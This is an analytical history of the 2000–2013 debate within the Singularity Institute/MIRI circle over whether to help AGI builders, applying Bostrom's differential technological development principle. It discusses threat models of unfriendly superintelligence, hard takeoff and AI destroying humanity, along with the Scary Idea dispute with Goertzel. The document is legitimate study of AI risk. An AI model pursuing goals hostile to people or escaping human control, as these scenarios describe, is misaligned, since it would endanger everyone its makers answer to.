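# Differential technological development as an argument against helping AGI builders

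## Friendly AI advocates and AGI builders, 2000 to 2013

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other technologies. Over the following decade, a small group around an American nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applied the principle to the question of whether to help people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general human abilities. The group believed that AGI could end humanity if its makers got its goals wrong, and they knew many of the people trying to build it. The argument against helping was that work on AGI's capabilities was already far ahead of work on its safety, so any help shortened the time left for safety work. The reply was that builders would have little reason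 to listen to safety advocates who shunned them.

### AGI, the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to handle the range of tasks that people can, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognizes speech. The parties did not agree on a more exact definition. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to shape the world according to one's preferences, and AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at this in virtually every domain of interest. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, and AGI as a computer system that follows roughly the same principles as the human mind. AIXI, a mathematical model of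 an ideal goal-seeking agent, is intelligent by Muehlhauser's definition but not by Wang's, so Wang thought that warnings based on such agents had little relevance to his own work. Muehlhauser seems right that a definition based on results also covers Wang's machines, if they work, though this does not establish what goals they would end up with.

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. In the version that concerned the Institute, the first AI able to do AI research works on its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. If computing hardware is plentiful by then, many copies can do this at once. One project's AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond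 it before anyone outside the project could respond, and the outcome would then depend heavily on what its researchers knew about safety. The speed of the process was in dispute. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the main debate about it, between the economist Robin Hanson and the Institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, to the end of 2008. Yudkowsky's circle called the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence the Singularity, which is where the Institute got its name.

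Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI designed so that its goals are, and stay, good for humanity. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gave the first full account of the design such a mind would need. Keeping the goals in place is a separate problem. In February 2011, the Institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that one of their main questions was how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal. An unfriendly AI is a superhuman AI without such goals, whether or not anyone meant harm. The Institute expected unfriendly AI to be the normal result. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser argued that billions of possible goal systems lead to human extinction, and he compared getting the first superintelligence to pursue human values to making the first atomic bomb explode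 in the shape of an elephant. He conceded to Wang that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time and might even be incoherent.

### The Singularity Institute and its change of purpose

Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000, and the founders meant to build advanced AI. The Institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI now describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to Timelines, the purpose listed in its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

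In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that between 1996 and 2000 he wanted any superintelligence as fast as possible, by every method that looked as if it might work. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, from the same series of autobiographical posts, reconstructs his argument of 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can't affect what anyone should do. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to find it for them. Building one is therefore either the right thing to do or no worse than anything else. He later saw that he had been wrong to assume that whatever reasoning compels an arbitrary mind to act must be the same as what people mean by "right". He also had a more practical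 reason to hurry. By about 1998 he had decided that molecular nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, and he concluded that AI had to arrive first, as he explained in *Raised in Technophilia*.

In a surviving exchange on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological progress, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not necessarily be moral, so people should build strong moral drives into it and take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that building in moral drives was "exactly the wrong answer". He also held that delay always did harm, and that circumstances affected only how much. A year later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring the Singularity about, and the Institute followed in the summer of 2000.

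By Eliezer Yudkowsky's own account, the Singularity Institute still intended in 2001 to start coding an AI as soon as it had the money, and he saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case his theory of morality turned out wrong. That July, the Institute launched a programming language for the project, called Flare, which it cancelled in 2003.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he changed his mind because of the concept of an optimization process, meaning any process that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, until a third process, which he invented as a plot device for a science-fiction story, led him to see all three as optimization processes. Such a process steers towards whatever its utility function (its ranking of outcomes) puts highest, and skill at steering does not make that ranking moral. He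 then reconsidered his 1997 design and concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone in the process. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realization to late 2002 and says it meant he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code.

The date is uncertain. Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the year, and a reader who remembered the period thought most of it had happened about a year earlier. MIRI gives only a range, 2000 to 2003. Apart from the mailing-list message and the plan, the evidence is Yudkowsky's own recollection, which he wrote in 2008 to teach a lesson about admitting mistakes. That purpose may have led him to make the turning point look sharper than it was.

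Yudkowsky still wanted to build AGI, but he now planned to work out the theory before writing the code. In April 2003 he was still telling his mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers". From 2007 its official purpose was to develop safe, self-modifying AGI and to foster a research community around it. In 2010 the stated purpose shifted to the theory of safe self-improving AI, and only in 2013 did building become something the organization would do "as necessary". Even then, in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described the mission as the organization doing the job itself, because civilization did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own. The Institute was therefore something of an AGI builder throughout the period, though on a slower plan than the others. It wanted some of the same programmers and donors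 as they did, which is a reason to examine its case against helping them carefully.

### The AGI builders

Ben Goertzel was the builder closest to the Institute. He chaired the AGI company Novamente and founded the AGI conference series, the main meeting for people working directly on general intelligence. He was also the Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, when it and Novamente started an AGI project called OpenCog. *Ben Goertzel*, an entry by radical_negative_one on the community's wiki, lists him as an adviser to the Institute who disagreed with it about the need for Friendly AI. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel accepted that AGI was a potential existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He denied that anyone had laid out a clear argument for the Institute's stronger claim that a builder who succeeded without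 a provably safe design would very probably wipe humanity out.

Wang taught at Temple University and edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. His system, NARS, was an attempt to build a machine that could reason with insufficient knowledge and resources. He expected any such machine's goals to change with experience, so its conduct would depend mainly on its education, much as a child's does. He thought nobody could work out how to educate it before knowing how to build it.

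Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was a builder in a looser sense, since he mostly wrote about how intelligent machines should be motivated. He had long disagreed with Yudkowsky, who had objected that an AI trained to value smiling faces might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that this objection confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which an agent learns to pursue reward, with one particular algorithm. By 2012 he worried less that an AI would fail to understand human values than that it would understand the values of its wealthy and powerful owners and dominate everyone else on their behalf.

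Shane Legg, who came from the mathematical side of the field, compiled 71 definitions of intelligence and proposed a formal measure of it with Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. In 2008, two years before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Legg commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that Yudkowsky's new plan was risky. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the cautious project was unlikely to finish first.

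These men agreed with the Institute on a good deal. Muehlhauser drew up six statements with Goertzel, and Wang and Hibbard also accepted them, though Wang said his agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. The statements included that AGI was likely that century, that it was a potential existential risk, that a good result would take careful effort, and that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. Legg did not take part. The other three accepted that AGI could be dangerous but disagreed with the Institute about what followed from that.

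Friendly AI advocates and AGI builders also belonged to the same small community. Yudkowsky and his readers had been arguing about superintelligence on the Extropians list since the 1990s, and from February 2000 they had their own list, SL4. In 2011 Yudkowsky planned to attend the AGI conference, hosted by Google, hoping to make the connections he would need for a Friendly AI team. At least one of the Institute's researchers had submitted a paper. Hibbard recommended the AGI conferences as a way to speed up safety research.

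The sums were also small. In early 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that it spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that. Another donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, and had found nobody. Both men also invested in DeepMind. With so few people and donors involved, a single introduction or grant could plausibly matter to either side.

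### Five kinds of help

Friendly AI advocates had money, staff, reputation, technical ideas and public attention that an AGI builder might want. These work in different ways, so an argument against giving one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Funding is the simplest case. The Institute gave OpenCog a grant in 2008, and private donors also had to decide whether to fund builders who approached them. A grant goes to one known project, and the funder can attach conditions or decline to renew it. It speeds the project up less if the builder would have found the money elsewhere.

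Staff are harder to assess, because a person brings opinions to a job as well as skill. The Institute told Karnofsky that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another, and offered this as a sign that outsiders took the Institute seriously. One could equally have seen it as supplying talent to a large builder, or as putting a sympathizer where he might do some good. There is no sign in the meeting notes that anyone compared these possibilities.

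Goertzel's title at the Institute helped his project's reputation by associating it with the people most worried about AGI. The Institute's reputation in turn benefited from the scientists and entrepreneurs who spoke at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Karnofsky was not much impressed by the speakers' participation, since few of them explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission.

Technical ideas caused the most open disagreement at that meeting. Karnofsky wanted the Institute to prove its competence with products or publications in harmless areas, and suggested speech recognition and translation. The staff replied that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission. He doubted that the risks outweighed the benefits, and they said they were still discussing it. Unlike a grant, a published idea is available to every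 builder at once, including careless ones, and nobody can take it back. Advocates could also help builders unintentionally by publishing safety research that turned out to be useful for making AI more capable.

Of the kinds of help that advocates can give AGI builders, public attention is the hardest to control. A book or lecture about the dangers of AGI also spreads the belief that AGI is possible and important, and its audience includes students, investors and officials who have not yet taken a side.

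An advocate's gift of money or an idea does little for a builder who would have obtained it elsewhere, and it may still gain the advocate a hearing. But if the builder lacked exactly that thing, the gift might help him reach AGI sooner, with less safety research done by then. People disagreed about whether giving builders any of these five things, rather than withholding it, made the first superhuman AI more or less likely to be a Friendly one.

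## The 2002 principle and how AI changed sides in it

Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks*, a long survey of the ways in which humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. The proposal takes up five short paragraphs near the end, in section 9.4. Much of Bostrom's argument concerns nanotechnology (the engineering of materials and machines atom by atom), and he had presented an earlier version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organization devoted to that technology. Worry about nanotechnology was common. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, had warned readers of *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Bostrom cited the article and thanked Joy for discussions.

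### From bans to the order of arrival

Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He limits this claim to a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Any ban will leak under those conditions, so whether it is enough depends largely on how much damage a leak does. Regulation that most countries obey may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a country that secretly makes them adds only a little to the total harm. But a single breach could wipe out humanity if the technology is a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild.

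Suppose, for illustration, that a ban leaves each of 100 capable laboratories with an independent 1 percent chance of cheating in a given year. Such a ban would work very well for the ozone layer, preventing about 99 percent of the damage, but terribly for the self-copying robot, because the chance that at least one laboratory cheats that year is about 63 percent.

According to Bostrom, people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive, though he notes that how much they can affect this depends on who "we" are. This led him to his principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The delay was meant to let protection arrive first, rather than to abandon a technology for good. By his definition, a civilization that stopped developing altogether would already have suffered an existential disaster, because it would have lost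 most of what it could have become.

The means of delay could still be drastic. In the section just before this one, Bostrom imagines a laboratory that has built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler at a time when dangerous replicators are much easier to make than any defence against them. He would have a coalition of states temporarily restrict the use of assemblers and monitor compliance. If a country refused to join and all persuasion failed, he would accept a preemptive strike. By comparison, declining to help the developers of a dangerous technology is about the mildest way of slowing it.

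Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a lock on the front door is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. His main example is nuclear power. Public opposition did not stop the industry as a whole, but he thinks it plausibly stopped or considerably delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential. It did this without a direct legislative ban, by making development so costly that much of the field went unexplored. Nielsen argues that public sentiment, among other things, can radically change a technology's commercial potential, so he rejects the objection that a technology too costly to develop doesn't have large potential.

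That seems right, and it weakens Bostrom's first step, because opponents of a technology may be able to reduce its commercial potential rather than take it as given. But nuclear power is a poor test of Bostrom's claim, since he had set aside technologies that need rare materials or large plants. Nielsen's lock also fits Bostrom's recommendation, because a ban that holds for fifteen years before it fails has slowed a dangerous technology by fifteen years. Bostrom is still right that nobody should rely on a ban alone when one breach would be fatal.

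AGI research in the 2000s met Bostrom's conditions fairly well. Builders could work in small groups with modest budgets, and both sides agreed that a voluntary halt was unlikely. AGI research has met the conditions less well since then. Nielsen describes the company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and which the United States pressed in 2018 to restrict its sales to China. He guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. Governments can use this bottleneck to restrict AI that depends on such chips. But Nielsen also observes that tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform a leading AI system a few years after it appears, so controlling the bottleneck may delay builders without stopping them permanently. None of this was much use to a small nonprofit in 2010, which had no prospect of getting a ban and mainly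 controlled its own money, staff and ideas.

### Offence, defence and the neutral advance

Bostrom's main example of a desirable order comes from nanotechnology. He feared bacteria-sized machines that copy themselves using ordinary organic matter and could eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sun. He expected such a weapon to be much easier to build than a defence, which he pictured as a planetary immune system. He therefore wanted the defence in place before many independent powers had the weapon, because a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote research on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them.

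Sorting technologies in this way is harder than his examples suggest. In the same paper, Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They quickly published the result. Few people would have listed mouse contraception as a dangerous technology beforehand. Nielsen adds several cases where the same technology can protect or threaten. Many analysts thought that a missile shield, though it looks defensive, would make a country more willing to strike first because it would be safe from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. In his experience, well-informed people often call a technology obviously defensive when others think it is obviously offensive.

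Bostrom considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, though it may protect people from natural hazards or do good in other ways. He made an exception for advances by "countries we identify as responsible", which he saw as advantageous to the extent that they increase "our" technological superiority over potential enemies.

An AGI builder seeking support could appeal to this exception. Progress towards AGI plausibly serves good and bad ends alike. But a careful project that makes such progress gains a lead over careless ones, so a donor might be right to help it even if the same knowledge would be neutral if everyone had it. The Singularity Institute needed a similar argument because it still meant to build a Friendly AI.

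The exception works less well for AGI than for weapons, however. A responsible government can own a weapon and decline to use it, so its good intentions provide much of the safety, but an unfriendly AI is dangerous whatever its makers intended. A responsible builder would therefore also have to know how to give the AI the right goals, and in the Institute's view nobody yet did. The builder must also keep its lead. If it publishes its methods, or its engineers leave for a competitor, the advance is neutral again. Finally, someone has to decide who counts as responsible. Bostrom left that decision to "we", and any builder is likely to count himself among the responsible.

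These difficulties don't rule out helping a builder who has a sound safety plan and keeps dangerous results private, but they mean a donor would have to examine the plan as well as the person. Nielsen points out another drawback, which applies to responsible parties too. Advances that favour neither attack nor defence still shift power within a society towards people who control technology.

### Superintelligence as a protective technology

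In section 9.4, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because it could reduce a broad range of threats. But he had also listed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the possible sudden causes of human extinction, which he tried to rank roughly by probability. It came after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation that humanity might be living in. His example was a machine that, when someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's early work on Friendly AI and thanked the Institute's Brian Atkins for comments.

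Bostrom nonetheless wanted superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that its benefits would be greater if it came before other dangerous technologies. It could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology enough to shorten the dangerous interval between the first replicators and the first reliable defences. Having nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom allowed one main exception. If it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading, or whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), then it might be useful to have nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

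To check the argument, let *S* be the probability that superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Let *N* be the probability that nanotechnology ends in catastrophe if people face it without a superintelligence's help, and let *M* be that probability if they have such help.

- If superintelligence comes first, humanity survives both with probability (1 − *S*)(1 − *M*).
- If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both with probability (1 − *N*)(1 − *S*).

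Both products contain the factor (1 − *S*), so the size of *S* doesn't affect which order is safer unless *S* is 100 percent. Bostrom's own rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential disaster, which means superintelligence should come first whenever *M* is smaller than *N*. Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 30 percent, *N* is 20 percent and *M* is 5 percent. Humanity then survives with probability 66.5 percent if superintelligence comes first and 56 percent if nanotechnology does.

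The 2002 paper therefore contains no argument against helping AGI builders and, if anything, supports helping them, since a donor who brings superintelligence forward would be doing what Bostrom recommended. He did not discuss donors or particular projects, and he must have had in mind a superintelligence that worked as intended, because a badly programmed one would not give useful advice. Still, he first used the principle to argue for speeding up superintelligence, which is the opposite of how opponents of AGI work use it.

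Nielsen doubts that *M* is smaller than *N*. If superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, getting it early would make nanotechnology more dangerous. He also wonders whether people classify technologies by whichever danger comes most easily to mind. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true. That may explain why Bostrom chose his comparison, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. Nielsen himself thinks it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will prove essential. A more serious problem is that the cancellation works only if *S* is the same no matter when superintelligence arrives. Even if people can't avoid a danger, they may be able to reduce it by preparing for it.

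### Friendly AI, nanotechnology and faster computers

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the question in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, which appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited. The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated August 31, so the views are a little older than the book. Yudkowsky announced the draft as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*, so it is a good guide to the Institute's thinking at the time.

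Like Bostrom, he advised people to consider how much they could realistically speed technologies up or slow them down, instead of asking whether to develop them at all. He added that these strategies differ in how many people must cooperate. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, which one group with enough money and talent can carry out. Slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy, which needs the cooperation of most of the people involved. Halting it tends to require everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible to get. Raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

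Refusing to help a builder does not fit neatly under any of these headings. A donor can refuse alone, as in a local strategy, but whether that slows the technology depends partly on what other donors do.

Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom that AI should come before nanotechnology. He was more pessimistic about defences against nanotechnology, because offence had outweighed defence for most of civilized history. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there was still no shield against a nuclear explosion. He thought an AI successfully made Friendly could help with nanotechnology and nearly any other problem, so he still saw AI as the remedy, as Bostrom had.

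But Yudkowsky specified that *Friendly* AI should come before nanotechnology, where Bostrom had written only of superintelligence. The distinction mattered for computers because Yudkowsky saw a gap between being able to build an AI and knowing how to make it safe. He argued that more computing power lets people build AI with less understanding of how minds work and does nothing to make the AI Friendly, so he counted any technology that increases computing power as a net negative. Bostrom had given the opposite advice. He expected faster computers to make people smarter and regulation easier to enforce, and he listed information technology, along with intelligence augmentation and surveillance, among the technologies with a strong initial case for pursuing them "as vigorously as possible".

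He thought that this gap would take a long time to close, because Friendly AI could not be invented at the last moment and added to a finished design. Two of the leading techniques already looked unsuitable to him. Neural networks, which learn from examples, were opaque to their own users. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, produced code that might do things besides what the programmer asked for. He thought neither could be trusted in a machine that had to keep the same goals while repeatedly redesigning itself. His nightmare was that the field would end up with mature, powerful and public techniques that produced unfriendly AI and could not be used for Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. He also thought it likely that the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence would largely determine the outcome, in which case somebody had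 to get Friendliness right at the first attempt.

If Yudkowsky was right, *S* depends on how much safety work exists when superintelligence arrives. Suppose that developing nanotechnology first gives safety researchers enough extra time to reduce *S* from 30 percent to 10 percent. Humanity then has a 72 percent chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first, compared with 66.5 percent if superintelligence does. Nanotechnology first is now the better order, even though the figures for nanotechnology have not changed.

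Yudkowsky did not conclude from this that nanotechnology should come first, because he expected it to supply enormous computers, which would make *S* larger. He also did not think that people could simply choose the order. Some hoped to upload and upgrade humans before building any AI. He replied that scanning and running a whole brain would take overwhelmingly more computing power than building an AI, and probably far better cognitive science. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747 when it would be easier to build the aircraft. He conceded that smarter humans would make Friendly AI easier, but he was unwilling to stop working on it in the hope that they would arrive in time. His argument favoured finishing the theory of Friendly AI sooner and not adding to the means of building AI without it.

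### Safe AI before AI of any kind

Over the next few years, the danger of AI became more prominent than its use as a remedy. Bostrom (2009), citing Yudkowsky, listed superintelligent machines with engineered viruses and nanotechnological weapons among the most severe existential risks of the century. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

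Around the start of 2012, Muehlhauser compiled a list of open problems for people who wanted to work on the risks of AI. One was which kinds of differential technological development to encourage, and how. He quoted Bostrom's definition and thought many applications were obvious, such as slowing technologies that pose an existential risk and speeding up vaccines and protective structures. Whole brain emulation was harder to place, because uploaded humans might solve the problem of Friendly AI, but research on emulation might first produce a dangerous AI modelled loosely on the brain. He also warned that publishing some safety work could bring unfriendly AI closer.

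Muehlhauser gave a more definite answer in a chapter written with Anna Salamon, a colleague at the Institute. He invited comments on it in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* while it was under peer review, and had linked a preprint by the end of March 2012. The chapter restated Bostrom's principle as differential intellectual progress. Applied to AI, this meant that progress on safety should outpace progress on capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be a safe one. Bostrom had some connection with the project, since he and Salamon had published an extended abstract under the same title, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), a year earlier. That does not establish that he agreed with the later recommendation.

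The move from technology to ideas made sense for the problems on Muehlhauser's list, such as how an agent can keep its goals when its picture of the world changes, and how to work out what humans want when their preferences are inconsistent. These are questions of mathematics and philosophy, so people can make progress on them without building any technology. The move also extended the principle to papers and conversations, which mattered a good deal to an organization that mostly produced ideas.

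The larger change was in what the principle compared. Bostrom had compared AI with nanotechnology, which are separate technologies, so helping AI researchers was a straightforward way to advance AI relative to nanotechnology. Muehlhauser and Salamon compared safe AI with AI of any kind. A safe superhuman AI is still a superhuman AI, so building one requires a great deal of knowledge about capability. Under the 2012 version, whether helping "AI" is good depends on how much the help advances safety and how much it advances everything else.

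Safety research can speed up without outpacing AGI research. Suppose a working safety theory is 40 years away at the present rate and AGI is 30 years away. If researchers work on safety 25 percent faster, the theory arrives in 32 years, which is still too late. They need to raise the rate by more than a third to finish first. If a piece of research brings both dates forward by five years, safety is still ten years behind. This research looks neutral, like Bostrom's advances in offence and defence, but it leaves less time for anyone to notice the problem and correct it.

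Bostrom's old reason for hurrying also still applies. While people wait for a safe AI, they remain exposed to engineered viruses, nuclear war and other dangers that a superintelligence might prevent. If a year of safety research lowers *S* from 30 percent to 29 percent, the delay reduces the overall risk only if the other dangers carry less than about a 1.4 percent chance of catastrophe in that year. Someone who expects nanotechnological weapons soon could therefore accept everything the Institute believed about AI and still want AGI early. The Institute's position makes most sense if *S* is high and safety research can lower it quickly.

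The reversal also changed whom the principle affected. In 2002, Bostrom wanted to delay the makers of biological weapons and destructive nanobots. Hardly anyone at the Foresight gathering would have been tempted to help them. Ten years later, the Institute had a reason to delay people it knew, such as Goertzel and Wang. Muehlhauser expected AI laboratories to be unfriendly to some forms of differential technological development that safety advocates favoured.

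## The argument against helping builders, premise by premise

A reason to want Goertzel and Wang to finish later does not by itself tell a donor to turn down a particular grant, or a researcher to keep a particular idea to himself. To get that far, the argument needs four premises:

1. AGI whose makers have no safety theory would probably be disastrous.
2. The theory needs time, so delaying AGI helps.
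3. Help to a builder brings AGI closer than it would otherwise have been.
4. The help does not buy enough safety to make up for the lost time.

A safety theory here means an account of how to build a Friendly AI. The argument fails if any premise is false. In public, the two sides argued mostly about how dangerous AGI would be, but they disagreed at least as much about the value of a delay.

### The Scary Idea

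In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel blogged about his AGI project, OpenCog, and drew many comments from people who shared the Institute's outlook. Several hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One told him that proceeding without being 100 percent sure an AGI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel doubted that this person worked for the Institute, but he had often heard the underlying belief from people who did. On October 29 he answered that belief, which he called the Scary Idea. It holds that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to cause the involuntary end of the human race.

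He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found the argument set out in one place, so he assembled it himself:

- A mind that someone picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for the real ones.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff (a very fast intelligence explosion) is fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping it.
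- Unless the AGI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed a great deal over time and already take several forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that level. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but had not been proven so, and he expected to learn this from experiments on early systems.

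His point about changing values is weak. Human values have changed among people who share most of their psychology, so this history is poor evidence about a machine that has, say, most human concerns but no interest in consent. His caution about takeoffs is better founded, since nobody had a way to calculate how likely one was. Yudkowsky's long 2013 analysis of the intelligence explosion has a chapter titled "Three Steps Toward Formality", and he described the subject as an open problem in the heading of the last chapter.

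Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising, and "Friendliness" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to build. If he was right, builders couldn't meet the Institute's standard, but an unproven AGI would be no less dangerous. His doubts weaken the second premise more, because extra time helps little if researchers spend it looking for a proof that doesn't exist. The argument against helping can still hold if some weaker theory would make AGI considerably safer.

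### Random minds and the missing paper

The dispute continued in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, which the two men wrote by turns between January and March 2012. Goertzel recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon gave in 2010 to a Singularity class he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012). As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. When he asked why, she replied that a random mind has effectively no chance of being Friendly.

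Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human architecture, though it would choose actions more rationally than people do, and then raise it with care and bring it into society. Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was still not zero, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry. This is only Goertzel's account, given about two years later, but he said he had had nearly the same argument with five other people around the Institute, including Yudkowsky.

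Goertzel was right about the random draw. Almost no random arrangement of steel beams makes a bridge, but most bridges stay up because engineers have a theory of structures and centuries of collapsed bridges to learn from. The rarity of friendly minds therefore matters only when combined with an estimate of how reliably AGI builders can build the mind they intend. Salamon would have done better to use the argument about fragile values, which was already on Goertzel's list, because it applies to a machine whose makers meant well and got its values nearly right.

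The argument from random minds was still in use in 2013, when a commenter under one of Yudkowsky's posts wrote that a powerful jumble of code which nobody understood would almost certainly be unfriendly, because Friendly AIs are a small fraction of possible designs. This version is more reasonable because it concerns builders who have no control over what kind of mind they produce.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a machine might abandon a bad goal. Goertzel thought that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, and that a highly intelligent system which learned from the world and could change its own goals would be very unlikely to end up with it. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and pointed out that the Institute had none for the opposite. Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid by human standards,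 but that this has no bearing on what a different kind of agent would do. Muehlhauser has the better argument. Even if intelligent machines do abandon pointless goals, it doesn't follow that they will come to care about people.

Goertzel wanted the Institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition for which no rigorous argument yet existed. A careful philosophical paper like David Chalmers's on the plausibility of a Singularity would be enough; he didn't insist on mathematics. Michael Anissimov, a long-time Institute staff member, had promised him a systematic argument after the 2010 post but had not produced one. Others told him to study Yudkowsky's writings until he found the argument implicit in them. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably be destructive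 to humanity.

Muehlhauser replied on March 11, 2012 that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He meant to write one, for the Scary Idea or for whatever he believed after working through the reasoning. His chapter with Salamon did not provide that argument, since it claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value, which Goertzel considered almost too obvious to dispute.

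This was a significant admission, because the Institute had been seeking donations for more than a decade and some of its supporters were accusing builders of planning mass murder. It shows that outsiders had no good reason to be nearly certain of disaster, but someone deciding whether to help a builder does not need to be nearly certain.

### How much risk is enough

According to Goertzel, Salamon went from calling the danger "almost sure" to calling it "non-zero". The argument doesn't require near certainty, but it does require more than a non-zero risk, because nearly every large project carries some risk, and so does doing without AGI. Goertzel, like Bostrom in 2002, hoped that AGI would protect people from other dangerous technologies.

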